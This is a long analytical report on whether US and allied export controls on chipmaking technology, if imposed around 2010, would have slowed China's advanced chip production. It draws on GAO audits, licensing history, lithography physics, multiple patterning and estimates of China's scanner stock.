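# Would export controls on chip technology have slowed China's advanced chipmaking if imposed a decade earlier?

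## What exactly is being asked, and what background does it need?

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, or that require the seller to get a licence first. The United States has used them against China's chip industry since 2018, at first targeting individual companies. On 7 October 2022 it restricted the whole country's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them and American help in running those machines. Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the other leading machine makers, introduced their own controls in 2023.

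By then Chinese factories had been buying chipmaking tools for years. Before 2018, American licensing policy let firms all along the supply chain sell to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and American exports of chipmaking tools to the country grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. China's share of the world's chip production capacity rose from almost nothing in 2000 to 20 percent in 2020, though foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of the capacity in China (Khan, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2021).

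The question is whether China's advanced chipmaking would now be further behind, and by how much, if comparable controls had been imposed about ten years earlier. No published study seems to model this scenario, so an answer has to draw on partial evidence: the rules at the time, the machines Chinese firms bought, the record of older embargoes, and the results since 2018.

### A decade before what?

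"A decade earlier" means 2012 if we count back from the October 2022 rule, or 2009 if we count back from 2019, when the Dutch government withheld the licence that the company ASML needed to ship its most advanced machines to China. Those machines print circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), and no other company sells them.

The choice of year matters less than the state of the technology in either year. No chip factory used EUV in 2009. ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV machine in 2010, and chipmakers began using EUV for volume production only around 2019. The same Dutch decision made ten years earlier would therefore have withheld a machine that nobody could yet use. The tool worth withholding was immersion DUV, which prints with 193 nm deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water.

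The American rule has the same problem. Its threshold is the 16/14 nm node. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing; smaller numbers mean denser chips, though recent names are labels, not measured sizes. In 2012 the densest processors on the market were Intel's, at 22 nm, so a 16/14 nm threshold would not have covered any factory. Only the rule's companion clause on non-planar transistors (switches that stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat) would have covered Intel's process.

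"Comparable" therefore has to mean relative to the best technology of the day. For 2022, advanced chips are logic chips at 16/14 nm or below. For earlier years, they are chips within one node of the best then in production, which in 2010 meant 45 nm and 32 nm. The 2022 ban on AI processors has no real counterpart that far back. AI researchers took up graphics processors in large numbers only after 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained on two of them, won a prominent contest by a wide margin.

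### How a chip gets made, and who supplies the means

An advanced chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of transistors, or electrical switches, under layers of wiring. Engineers design it with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out the circuit and checks it for errors before manufacture. They usually also license some ready-made blocks of circuitry. A factory, called a fab, then makes the chip. Intel runs its own fabs, but Nvidia and many others use a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry in the world, and SMIC in Shanghai is the largest in China.

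The fab builds the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of material. The fab coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it from a master plate called a photomask. A developing bath washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the uncovered film. Inspection machines check for defects and measure whether the new layer lines up with the one below. The fab then repeats the cycle for the next layer.

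An advanced chip takes hundreds of such steps, spread over two or three months, and errors compound. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 61 percent of the chips work. At 99 percent per step, fewer than one in a hundred do. This is only an illustration, because real steps do not fail independently, but it shows how a fab can have every machine it needs and still be unable to make chips at a sensible cost. The success rate depends heavily on the engineers who tune and repair the machines, many of whom work for the machines' makers.

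| Input | Leading suppliers outside China |
|---|---|
| EDA software | United States: Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which has a German parent |
| Licensed circuit designs | United Kingdom (Arm), United States |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML); Japan (Nikon, Canon) for less advanced ones |
| Deposition and etching machines | United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research), Japan (Tokyo Electron), Netherlands (ASM International) |
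| Inspection machines | United States (KLA), Japan |
| Photoresists and silicon wafers | Japan above all; for wafers also Taiwan, Germany and South Korea |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC), South Korea (Samsung), United States (Intel) |

American, Japanese and Dutch companies supply 90 percent of the world's machines for making advanced chips, according to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). That makes the machines a chokepoint, meaning a necessary input with so few suppliers that their governments can withhold it. Khan also counts photomasks, photoresists, EDA software and design licences as chokepoints. China's early subsidies did little to remove them. By Khan's figures, only 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion went to tools and materials, while 65 percent went to fabs and 17 percent to chip designers, both of which used such money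 to buy foreign inputs.

### Three versions of an earlier cut-off

The October 2022 rule is the natural model for an earlier one, and Rasser and Wolf break it into five parts. It bars the supply of leading graphics processors to anyone in China. It stops American companies from selling China machines that are specific to advanced logic chips and have no foreign substitute. It forbids Americans to service or otherwise support advanced fabs there. It cuts off China's own toolmakers from American parts, software and technology. It also blocks the supply of foreign goods made with American technology to Chinese supercomputers and 28 companies that had supported the military's high-performance computing.

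Two of these parts, on processors and on supercomputers, rely on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Since every fab uses some American equipment, the United States can claim authority over chips made abroad that never enter the country.

In the *full early package*, controls like these begin around 2010 to 2012, with thresholds set for the technology of the time, and the allies adopt matching controls from the start. The package includes design software, which the actual American rules added in stages. The United States did not have matching allied controls in October 2022, when it acted alone after talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments had failed to produce an agreement.

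The *US-only early package* has the same American rules but no allied ones. Its effect depends on how quickly foreign firms could have replaced what American firms withheld. In 2022 Rasser and Wolf thought that Tokyo Electron and ASM International could produce substitutes for some of the American tools within months. The two packages overlap somewhat because the foreign direct product rule lets the US government forbid some foreign sales without foreign consent, though doing so strains diplomatic relations.

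The third version, the *enforced two-generation limit*, is milder. American officials already had an informal practice of keeping China about two nodes behind, and in this version the government writes it into rules and applies it strictly. Each time the leading chipmakers reach a new node, China may buy what it needs to make a better chip than before, whereas the 2022 rule aimed to freeze Chinese production where it was. At the start of 2021, by Khan's account, China made small amounts of 14 nm chips while the leaders were at 5 nm, three generations and six years ahead. A two-generation limit would have allowed China to make 10 nm chips. Such a limit could have held China back only in years when its fabs were closer to the leaders, or by denying them up-to-date machines that they learned on and later used to make more advanced chips.

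### What "slowed" can mean

A ban might delay the first working chip at a given node. This outcome is the easiest to put a date on, since an outside laboratory can open a phone and examine the chips inside, so public argument tends to focus on it.

Earlier controls might instead barely change that date but reduce volume and yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A fab can produce a few chips on time with a difficult process and still lose money on every wafer for years. In 2020, for example, China had reached the 14 nm node but was making only a "small amount" at it.

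Export controls might instead reduce the computing power available for AI, which depends on how many capable chips Chinese developers can use, regardless of who made the chips or where they are. That includes imported chips and those rented from foreign data centres. A policy can move this outcome and the other two in opposite directions. Khan proposed denying China chipmaking tools while broadly permitting chip exports for peaceful commercial use, so that the country would stay dependent on imports. Under that policy, Chinese fabs fall behind and most Chinese AI developers lose little. A ban on finished chips alone restricts the developers but leaves the fabs with their tools and gives them a captive market.

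### The controls since 2018

Until 2022 the United States mostly restricted named companies, usually through the Entity List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security places foreign firms on this list, and suppliers then need a licence to supply them with specified American goods. The dates below for American rules from October 2022 to September 2025 largely follow the Congressional Research Service.

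| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The US bars American firms from supplying ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker; it lifts the ban in July |
| October 2018 | The US puts Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker, on the Entity List |
| May 2019 | The US puts Huawei, the phone and telecoms company, on the Entity List |
| 2019 | The Dutch government withholds ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China |
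| May 2020 | The US extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign fabs make for Huawei |
| December 2020 | The US puts SMIC on the Entity List, with the strictest treatment for tools for 10 nm and below |
| October 2022 | The US imposes country-wide controls on advanced chips, tools and support |
| July to September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, requires licences for more types of advanced tools |
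| October 2023 | The US catches chips that Nvidia had adapted to fall just under the 2022 limits, and tightens the tool controls |
| December 2024 | The US extends the foreign direct product rule to tools, adds the fast memory that AI chips need, and lists 140 more entities |
| January 2025 | The US issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips; the new administration drops it in May |
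| April to August 2025 | The US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then approves sales for 15 percent of the proceeds |
| May to July 2025 | The US requires licences for EDA sales to China, then withdraws the demand after China agrees to resume licensing rare-earth magnets |
| September 2025 | The US extends Entity List controls to affiliates of listed firms; it suspends the rule in November |
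| January 2026 | The US opens sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to case-by-case review |
| April 2026 | The US halts some tool shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker |
| May 2026 | The US confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms need licences for advanced AI chips |
| November 2026 | The US restricts remote access to AI chips and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

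Most of the 2026 changes concern finished AI chips, so they affect computing power more than chipmaking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 and its equivalents with individual review. The conditions include a cap on shipments to China at half of what American customers receive. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) dates the guidance on subsidiaries to 31 May. Lawyers saw that guidance as a clarification, not a new curb, according to Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*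 (2026). The rule on affiliates remains suspended until 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

The November rule took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials fear diversion. It also affects manufacturing, by leaving foundries fewer ways to show that a chip for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

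Two other developments in 2026 affect the fabs directly. The April letters covered tools and materials for two Hua Hong plants that American officials believe may make China's most sophisticated chips, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In early December, the act's backers were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and give allies 150 days to match the American controls, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). Four years after the October 2022 rule, the United States is still trying to align its allies' controls fully with its own.

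### The main answers

One view is that earlier controls would have done more damage, because Chinese fabs had not yet bought the machines or gained the experience that their later progress depended on. A second is that the controls would have leaked, or failed outright without allied support, since Japanese and Dutch firms could have sold China much of what American firms withheld. A third is that a ban around 2010 would have started China's drive for self-reliance sooner, so China would now have better tools of its own.

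## What controls did China already face before 2018?

Long before 2010, American companies needed government licences to sell China many advanced chipmaking tools, so an early cut-off would have tightened an existing system. Two audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, describe that system. *Export Controls* (2002) draws on interviews with more than 170 people in industry, universities and governments, tours of fabs in China, and an analysis of the Commerce Department's licensing data. For *Export Controls* (2008), GAO returned to Beijing and Shanghai to see how far the fabs had advanced and how licensing had changed.

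### How far behind the auditors found China

The auditors measured the gap by feature size, roughly the width of the smallest structures a fab can make. In 1986 the best Chinese fabs made features of 5 microns (5,000 nm), while American fabs had reached 1 micron and were seven to ten years ahead. By 2001 China had reached 0.18 microns and the United States 0.13, a gap of two years or less. In July 2008 SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, was producing at 65 nm and American companies at 45 nm, still about one generation apart.

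Foreign companies did much to close the gap. Of the eight newest large fabs in China in 2002, five were joint ventures with firms such as NEC and Philips, and the other three, including SMIC, were entirely foreign-funded. GAO reported that imports made up nearly 97 percent of equipment spending by fabs in China in 2006. Two Chinese toolmakers had advanced machines on trial at fabs such as SMIC, but China had no lithography supplier of its own. The United States also had no leading-edge lithography supplier, because a Dutch company had bought its last competitive one in 2001.

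The figures for 2001 overstate China's capability. The Defense Department objected that SMIC's own press release gave 0.25 microns, not 0.18, and that the company had made almost nothing that year. It also cited a RAND Corporation study that put China six to eight years behind. GAO answered that RAND had used data from 1997, whereas GAO's figure came from SMIC's managers. But GAO's figure described what good engineers could get out of the machines, not how much China produced. According to an industry estimate in the later audit, 82 percent of China's capacity even in 2006 was for chips four to seven generations old, and only about 7 percent was within a generation of the best.

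### The two-generation practice

In March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration and a senior Defense Department official told the auditors that the government used export controls to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations behind the best commercial production, which then meant about three to four years. Nobody had put this goal in writing, and the published regulations set no limit tied to the state of the art. They told officials to approve most sales to China and to reserve long reviews or refusals for items that would directly and significantly help its military in fields such as electronic warfare and air superiority.

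When the auditors circulated their draft, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that any such policy existed. But Commerce acknowledged in its detailed comments that officials kept "certain exports" two generations behind and had sometimes approved better machines for plants wholly owned by American companies. State cited the licence for a Motorola plant in Tianjin as evidence that there was no such limit. The auditors replied that Motorola's equipment was for 0.25-micron chips, two generations behind the leading 0.13, so the licence was consistent with the practice. The denials and the admissions are compatible if the limit was a rule of thumb that officials applied to some licences and waived for others.

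Export controls did not achieve the rule-of-thumb goal of keeping China two generations behind in chipmaking. China was about one generation behind, and in January 2002 the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association told a government commission that the objective was not being met because the same tools were on sale elsewhere.

The State Department argued that without controls, China would almost certainly have obtained better equipment earlier and with fewer restrictions on its use. GAO declined to speculate. State was probably right that the controls held back China's access to equipment, but neither agency estimated by how much.

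### How licensing worked

An exporter applied to Commerce for permission to ship a particular item to a particular customer. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy reviewed the application and could approve it, deny it or return it without a decision. An approval usually came with conditions, which might specify the smallest features the buyer could make with a machine or which customers the buyer could serve.

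American officials rarely refused licences to sell chipmaking tools and materials to China. From fiscal 1997 to 2000 they approved 64.6 percent of applications for tools and 78.3 percent of those for materials. They seem to have returned most of the rest without a decision, since they denied only about half a percent of the nearly $1.6 billion in sales under review. In fiscal 2002 to 2007 the Commerce Department approved another 1,466 licences for tools and materials. Of these, 903, or 62 percent, required American officials to check after delivery that the buyer was using the item as agreed.

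In 2002, GAO found that American officials had not inspected any chipmaking equipment in China for five years, partly because the Chinese government set the schedule. A 2004 agreement allowed more visits, but GAO still described them as limited in 2008. The Commerce Department forbade GAO to publish the number of visits, so it is unclear how often they took place.

These checks mattered because machines can often make smaller features than their licences allow. Engineers could tune equipment designed for 0.25 to 0.18 microns to make features of 0.18 to 0.13 microns, though with lower yield. Without inspections, officials had to rely largely on the buyer's promise to respect a limit on feature size. The enforced two-generation limit would have had the same weakness, unless officials had refused any machine that could be tuned to exceed it.

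### Trusted customers

From June 2007 the United States went further and let some customers in China skip individual licences. Under the Validated End-User programme, a company in China submitted a list of the items it wanted, accepted visits by American officials and undertook to use the items only for civilian purposes. A committee from several departments then had to approve the company unanimously. Three of the first five companies to qualify that October could receive chipmaking tools or materials: the Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials, Hua Hong NEC and SMIC.

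By June 2008 only one of those three had received anything under the programme, and 94 percent of American tool exports to China still went under ordinary or bulk licences. China's Ministry of Commerce had forbidden companies to host foreign inspectors without its permission. GAO recommended suspending the programme until the two governments agreed on terms for visits. The US Commerce Department disagreed, saying the 2004 agreement was enough.

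SMIC kept its status until 2016, when the United States removed it at the company's request, according to Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020). Khan guesses that SMIC had begun, or was planning, work with the Chinese government that would have broken the programme's rules. The American government was therefore treating China's leading chipmaker as a trusted customer in the years when the early packages would have begun.

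The list of tools that needed a licence was also shrinking. Commerce removed an important class of etching tools from its control list in 2016, after finding that China could get them elsewhere. By 2018, Khan found, American firms filed only seven applications to sell China chipmaking tools, and officials approved all seven. Design software was not on the list.

In 2020 the rule on lithography tools did not cover even the best immersion DUV machines, which chipmakers used for nodes down to 7 nm. It covered tools that could print features of 45 nm or less, and it calculated that size as the wavelength of the light times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. For the best immersion machines this gives 193 nm × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. In 2008 GAO still listed photo-optical lithography equipment among the items that needed a licence for China,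 so officials in 2010 could have refused more exports than their successors could ten years later.

### Why Wassenaar did not bind the allies

Refusing export licences could hold China back only if other suppliers refused the same customers. Supplier countries could agree to do so through the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which had 33 members at the time of the first audit. Members keep a common list of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself what to license. CoCom, the arrangement's Cold War predecessor, had required unanimous consent for many such sales. Under Wassenaar, members had no veto over each other's sales, and no rule stopped one from selling what another had just refused to sell.

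In May 1998, the American government refused Emcore, a New Jersey company, a licence to sell the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute a machine for metal organic chemical vapour deposition, which grows thin crystal layers for specialised chips. It refused because the institute might divert the machine to military use. The institute then bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron, a German company. Washington protested to Berlin, but Emcore had already lost a sale worth millions of dollars.

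Machines of this kind make chips from compound materials used in satellites and missiles, among other things, so the case is weak evidence about silicon logic chips. Another case from the first audit is more relevant. In 2001 SMIC ordered a photomask-making machine from the Californian company ETEC, but grew tired of waiting for the American licence and bought one from Micronic in Sweden. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model. Trade-association members had named six sales lost to foreign rivals in this way, but the auditors could verify only these two.

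According to GAO, the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. For 97 percent of the electronics items on the list, members had made no commitment to tell one another about the exports they approved.

Industry officials told the auditors in 2002 that a fab could buy everything it needed from outside the United States. If so, China could have avoided early US-only controls by buying much of its equipment elsewhere, at least at the start of the decade. But Commerce noted that all the producing countries were Wassenaar members, and Defense counted at most five countries making most of the equipment. Those governments could have blocked most sales if they had chosen to act together.

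### The gap from 1986 to 2018

The table extends the auditors' figures, which end in 2008. For later years it uses the approximate dates when SMIC and the leading companies, Intel and then TSMC, began volume production. The last column uses the auditors' definition of a generation, a reduction of about 28 percent in feature size. It is only a rough guide for recent years because node names no longer correspond to actual feature sizes.

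| Year | Best production in China | Leading production | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5,000 nm | 1,000 nm | 4.9 |
| 1994 | 3,000 nm | 350 nm | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 800 nm | 250 nm | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 350 nm | 180 nm | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 180 nm (disputed) | 130 nm | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 65 nm | 45 nm | 1.1 |
| 2012 | 40 nm (SMIC) | 22 nm (Intel) | 1.8 |
| 2015 | 28 nm (SMIC) | 14 nm (Intel) | 2.1 |
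| 2018 | 28 nm (SMIC) | 7 nm (TSMC) | 4.2 |

On this measure, China fell further behind until the mid-1990s, caught up quickly between 1994 and 2001, and then lost ground again after 2008. The 2018 figure overstates the loss, because SMIC started making 14 nm chips in late 2019, which cut the gap to about two generations. It also leaves out TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which began making 16 nm chips in 2018.

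The gap between the two foundries is steadier when measured node by node. TSMC started volume production at 40 nm in 2008, at 28 nm in 2011 and at 16 nm in 2015. SMIC reached 40 nm in about 2012, 28 nm in 2015 and 14 nm in late 2019. SMIC was about four years behind each time, up from about two years at 65 nm.

Enforcing the two-generation limit would therefore have mattered most between 2001 and 2008, when China was only one generation behind. By 2012 SMIC was almost two generations behind, but the limit would still have caused some delay, because a fab buys its machines a year or more before it sells chips made on them. To make 28 nm chips in 2015, SMIC needed suitable tools by about 2013 or 2014, when Intel's 22 nm process was only one generation ahead of 28 nm.

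### What else held SMIC back

SMIC fell behind in years when it could buy most of the tools it wanted, so export controls are unlikely to be the main reason. It also licensed IBM's 45 nm process technology in late 2007 and expected to start commercial production in 2009, but started about three years later than that.

Lack of money was one problem for SMIC, which made a loss every year from 2005 to 2009. In 2010 TSMC spent nearly $6 billion on plant and equipment, while SMIC spent less than $1 billion. A foundry that buys fewer machines processes fewer wafers, so it has fewer chances to find out why its chips fail.

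SMIC also faced lawsuits from TSMC, which sued it in 2003 for stealing trade secrets and infringing patents. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million, but TSMC sued again in 2006, accusing it of breaking the settlement. After a California jury found against SMIC in November 2009, it agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC about 8 percent of its shares. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, resigned. In 2011 the chairman died, a leadership fight followed, and the chief executive left. SMIC's later progress also suggests that a few people mattered a lot, since it started 14 nm production two years after hiring Liang Mong-song, who had led research at TSMC and then worked for Samsung.

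Licensing may still have had some effect. One delay drove SMIC to turn to Micronic, and other delays may never have been reported to auditors. A ban in 2010 would have hit SMIC when it was weak and perhaps easier to stop, but SMIC could not have used the withheld machines well for several years anyway.

### The end of the practice

In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Wolf, a former Commerce official, attributes the controls' narrow scope to a change in their purpose after the Cold War. They had served a broad strategy against the Soviet bloc, but from 1996 governments controlled an item because it had an identifiable use in weapons, and the lists deliberately did not single out countries. That standard gave officials little basis for withholding ordinary commercial tools just to keep a rival's whole industry behind.

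Letting China buy older tools also suited the American companies that made them. *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, an unsigned essay, gives two commercial reasons for keeping China about two generations behind and no further: American toolmakers pay for research with their Chinese sales, and they would lose those sales to foreign rivals if the United States acted alone.

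On 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, publicly abandoned the practice of trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, which he called a "sliding scale". Three departments had told GAO that no such policy existed. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Three weeks later, the October rule replaced the sliding scale with a fixed threshold.

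## What would a ban on chipmaking machines, above all lithography, have stopped?

Around 2010, Chinese fabs bought nearly all their equipment abroad. In 2006, they spent about $1.6 billion on foreign equipment and $56 million on Chinese equipment, according to industry estimates in GAO's second audit. Spending on Chinese equipment had more than doubled since 2003. More than 50 Chinese companies made chipmaking equipment, but only two made any for advanced chips. If every supplier country had stopped selling, China could have built almost no new advanced capacity.

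The effect of a narrower ban is harder to judge, because a fab can sometimes make up for a missing machine by running an older one more often. How well this works depends mostly on lithography.

### How fine a pattern a machine can print

Advanced fabs print with scanners, lithography machines that sweep the pattern across the wafer. A short formula gives the finest pattern a scanner can print in one pass:

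smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. The factor k1 stands for everything apart from the light and the lens, such as the photoresist, the angle of the illumination and the corrections drawn into the photomask. Engineers have lowered k1 over decades, but for dense lines printed in one exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

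A dry scanner, with air between lens and wafer, uses 193 nm light and has an aperture of up to 0.93. If k1 is 0.28, close to its limit, the smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 0.93, or about 58 nm. The aperture can't exceed 1 in air, but water raises that limit to about 1.44. The best immersion scanners reach 1.35, which reduces the half-pitch to about 40 nm. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light, and this shorter wavelength reduces the half-pitch much further, to about 16 nm, even with an aperture of 0.33 and a less demanding k1 of 0.4.

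The patterns on a chip are larger than its node name suggests. At the 28 nm node, the tightest wiring has a half-pitch of about 45 nm, so an immersion scanner can print it in one pass but a dry scanner cannot. This fits Khan's account of industry practice, in which most chipmakers adopted immersion scanners at 45 nm and needed them from 28 nm on. Intel was the exception at 45 nm, keeping its dry scanners and printing some layers twice.

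The American licensing rule did not cover the best immersion scanners in 2020 because it used this formula with k1 fixed at 0.35, which was too high to include machines that could print 40 nm. An early ban would have needed a lower k1 or a rule against all immersion scanners.

### Printing a layer in several passes

Fabs can get below the limit by building up one layer in stages, called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the fab divides the lines between two photomasks, each with every second line. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the scanner's limit, but the finished lines are twice as dense.

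Another version needs only one exposure for the lines. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, covers them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, and then removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for each ridge, and they act as a stencil for lines at half the original spacing. Repeating these steps gives a quarter of the spacing. The fab then needs further exposures to cut the lines into a useful circuit.

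| Scanner | Smallest half-pitch in one pass | With density doubled | With density quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 58 nm | 29 nm | 15 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 40 nm | 20 nm | 10 nm |
| EUV | 16 nm | 8 nm | 4 nm |

The tightest wiring on TSMC's first 7 nm chips had a half-pitch of about 20 nm, and the transistors' silicon fins had one of about 15 nm. Immersion scanners can make the wiring with double patterning and the fins with quadruple patterning. TSMC made these chips without EUV, which it added in a later version of the process.

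Each extra pass means more coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring. In the earlier example of 500 steps that each succeed 99.9 percent of the time, adding 200 steps would lower the share of working chips from 61 to 50 percent. Alignment also becomes critical. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm off in a pattern with 20 nm gaps, one gap shrinks to 17 nm and the next grows to 23 nm. The same error would hardly matter with 80 nm gaps. In an interview for *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), the economist Samirul Ariff Othman gives the same reasons for expecting lower yields from immersion than from EUV. The fab also needs more scanners, since a layer that takes three exposures occupies a machine three times as long as a layer that takes one.

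### What an early ban would have had to cover

Only ASML and Nikon sold immersion scanners in 2010. ASML now has 98.7 percent of that market, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, but Nikon was then a serious rival whose scanners Intel used for 32 nm chips. The United States made no immersion scanners. It could have withheld some parts, such as the lasers that the Californian company Cymer supplied to ASML, but Gigaphoton in Japan also made such lasers. The US-only early package would therefore have left China's supply of scanners largely intact. The full early package would have required Dutch and Japanese bans.

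Without immersion scanners, Chinese fabs could still have reached 45 nm with dry ones, as Intel did. In theory they could also have reached the 28 nm node, which requires 45 nm features, because a dry scanner with double patterning can print features as small as 29 nm. But no company seems to have made 28 nm chips in volume that way, and Khan counts only immersion and EUV scanners as capable of it. A ban on immersion scanners alone would probably have stopped Chinese fabs somewhere between 45 nm and 28 nm. A wider ban that included dry 193 nm scanners would have held them near 65 nm, where SMIC already was.

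The enforced two-generation limit would have worked badly for lithography, because immersion scanners serve every node from 45 nm down to 7 nm. Khan recommends controlling scanners partly because they are highly specific to particular nodes, which makes a threshold easy to draw. That is true of the steps from dry to immersion and from immersion to EUV, but not of the nodes that share immersion scanners. Once Intel reached 14 nm in 2014, a two-generation limit would have let China buy scanners for 28 nm. Chinese engineers could later have used many of the same machines for 14 nm, and the best of them for 7 nm. The limit would have delayed the purchase by a few years and had little effect after that.

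### How many scanners China had

There seems to be no published count of China's immersion scanners around 2010, but SMIC's production allows a rough estimate. SMIC was then making 65 nm chips, which do not need immersion. It first used immersion at 40 nm, which it reached in about 2012.

SMIC's capital budget for 2010, less than $1 billion, also limited how many immersion scanners it could have bought. Machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), congressional testimony by a former White House official who wants tighter controls. If SMIC spent a quarter of its machine budget on lithography and an immersion scanner cost around $50 million, it could have bought three or four that year at most. Foreign-owned fabs probably had more, above all the large plant of the Korean memory maker Hynix in Wuxi. The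 country plausibly had ten to thirty in total, with fewer than ten in Chinese-owned fabs, but this is an order-of-magnitude guess that depends on assumed prices and budget shares.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by an anonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that China now has about 350 immersion scanners. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines, including dry ones, from 2021 to 2024 alone. If these figures are roughly right, more than nine in ten of the immersion scanners now in China arrived after the early packages would have begun. This is the best evidence that an early ban could have done more than the later ones. SMIC had almost no capacity at 45 nm in 2010, but it had substantial capacity by 2021, which is why Khan rated a 45 nm threshold that year as only moderately effective.

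However, a few scanners can support a lot of production at older nodes. Suppose a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs two-thirds of the time, which gives 72,000 exposures a month. It can support about 7,200 wafers a month at 28 nm if each needs ten immersion exposures, but only 1,800 at 7 nm if each needs forty.

SMIC's output at 28 nm was small for years. Khan reports that the node brought in 6.5 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2020, or roughly $60 million. At about $3,000 a wafer, that is some 7,000 wafers a month, about what one busy scanner can process. A fab would want several scanners in case one broke down. Still, if SMIC already had five when the ban began, a ban on sales alone might not have prevented the 28 nm production it achieved. It would have prevented most of the later growth and any volume production of 7 nm chips. Starting the ban in 2010 instead of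 2012 could therefore have made a large difference.

Scanners of that period were also less suited to advanced work. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i in 2009 and the NXT:1980Di in 2015. AI Futures Project treats the NXT:1980Di as capable of 7 nm. Both machines have an aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives them the same resolution, but the later one places patterns more accurately, and multiple patterning depends on that accuracy.

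### Used machines, repairs and supplies

Chinese fabs could also have bought used machines. In 2010 these would mostly have been dry scanners, because immersion scanners had been in volume production for only a few years and their first owners still needed them. GAO found that used equipment let China make more chips but not better ones. It added that the extra chips could still help the military, since weapons generally use older chips.

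A scanner ban would not have prevented small batches of advanced chips either, because electron-beam machines can draw a pattern point by point without a photomask. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes these machines as far too slow for volume production, but Khan wanted them controlled because a military customer may need only a few chips.

Smuggling whole scanners would have been difficult, because the machines fill rooms and break easily, and their makers usually help to install them. Khan knew of no case in which anyone had diverted chipmaking equipment within China. Parts are easier to move. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes Chinese engineers salvaging components from old ASML machines and buying others second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediary companies. Auctions in China were still selling older ASML equipment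 in October 2025. Under an early ban, this second-hand trade would have been smaller at first and grown as fabs elsewhere retired their immersion scanners.

Experts disagree about what happens to scanners without their maker's help. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. Khan calls the loss of existing machines speculative and says it could take years. He adds that it would require controls on technical data as well as on goods, since foreign companies could otherwise keep offering repairs. *Lithography War* warns that forcing ASML to withdraw could instead help Chinese toolmakers, who could take its scanners apart and collect the data they generate, which even the fabs that run them cannot see.

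That objection is stronger now than it would have been in 2010. Chinese engineers would have had only a handful of scanners to study, and a fab with five could not easily have spared one for that. SMIC also had little experience with immersion lithography, so it would have relied heavily on ASML's engineers to start production. Withholding service for the machines already delivered might have mattered more than banning further sales.

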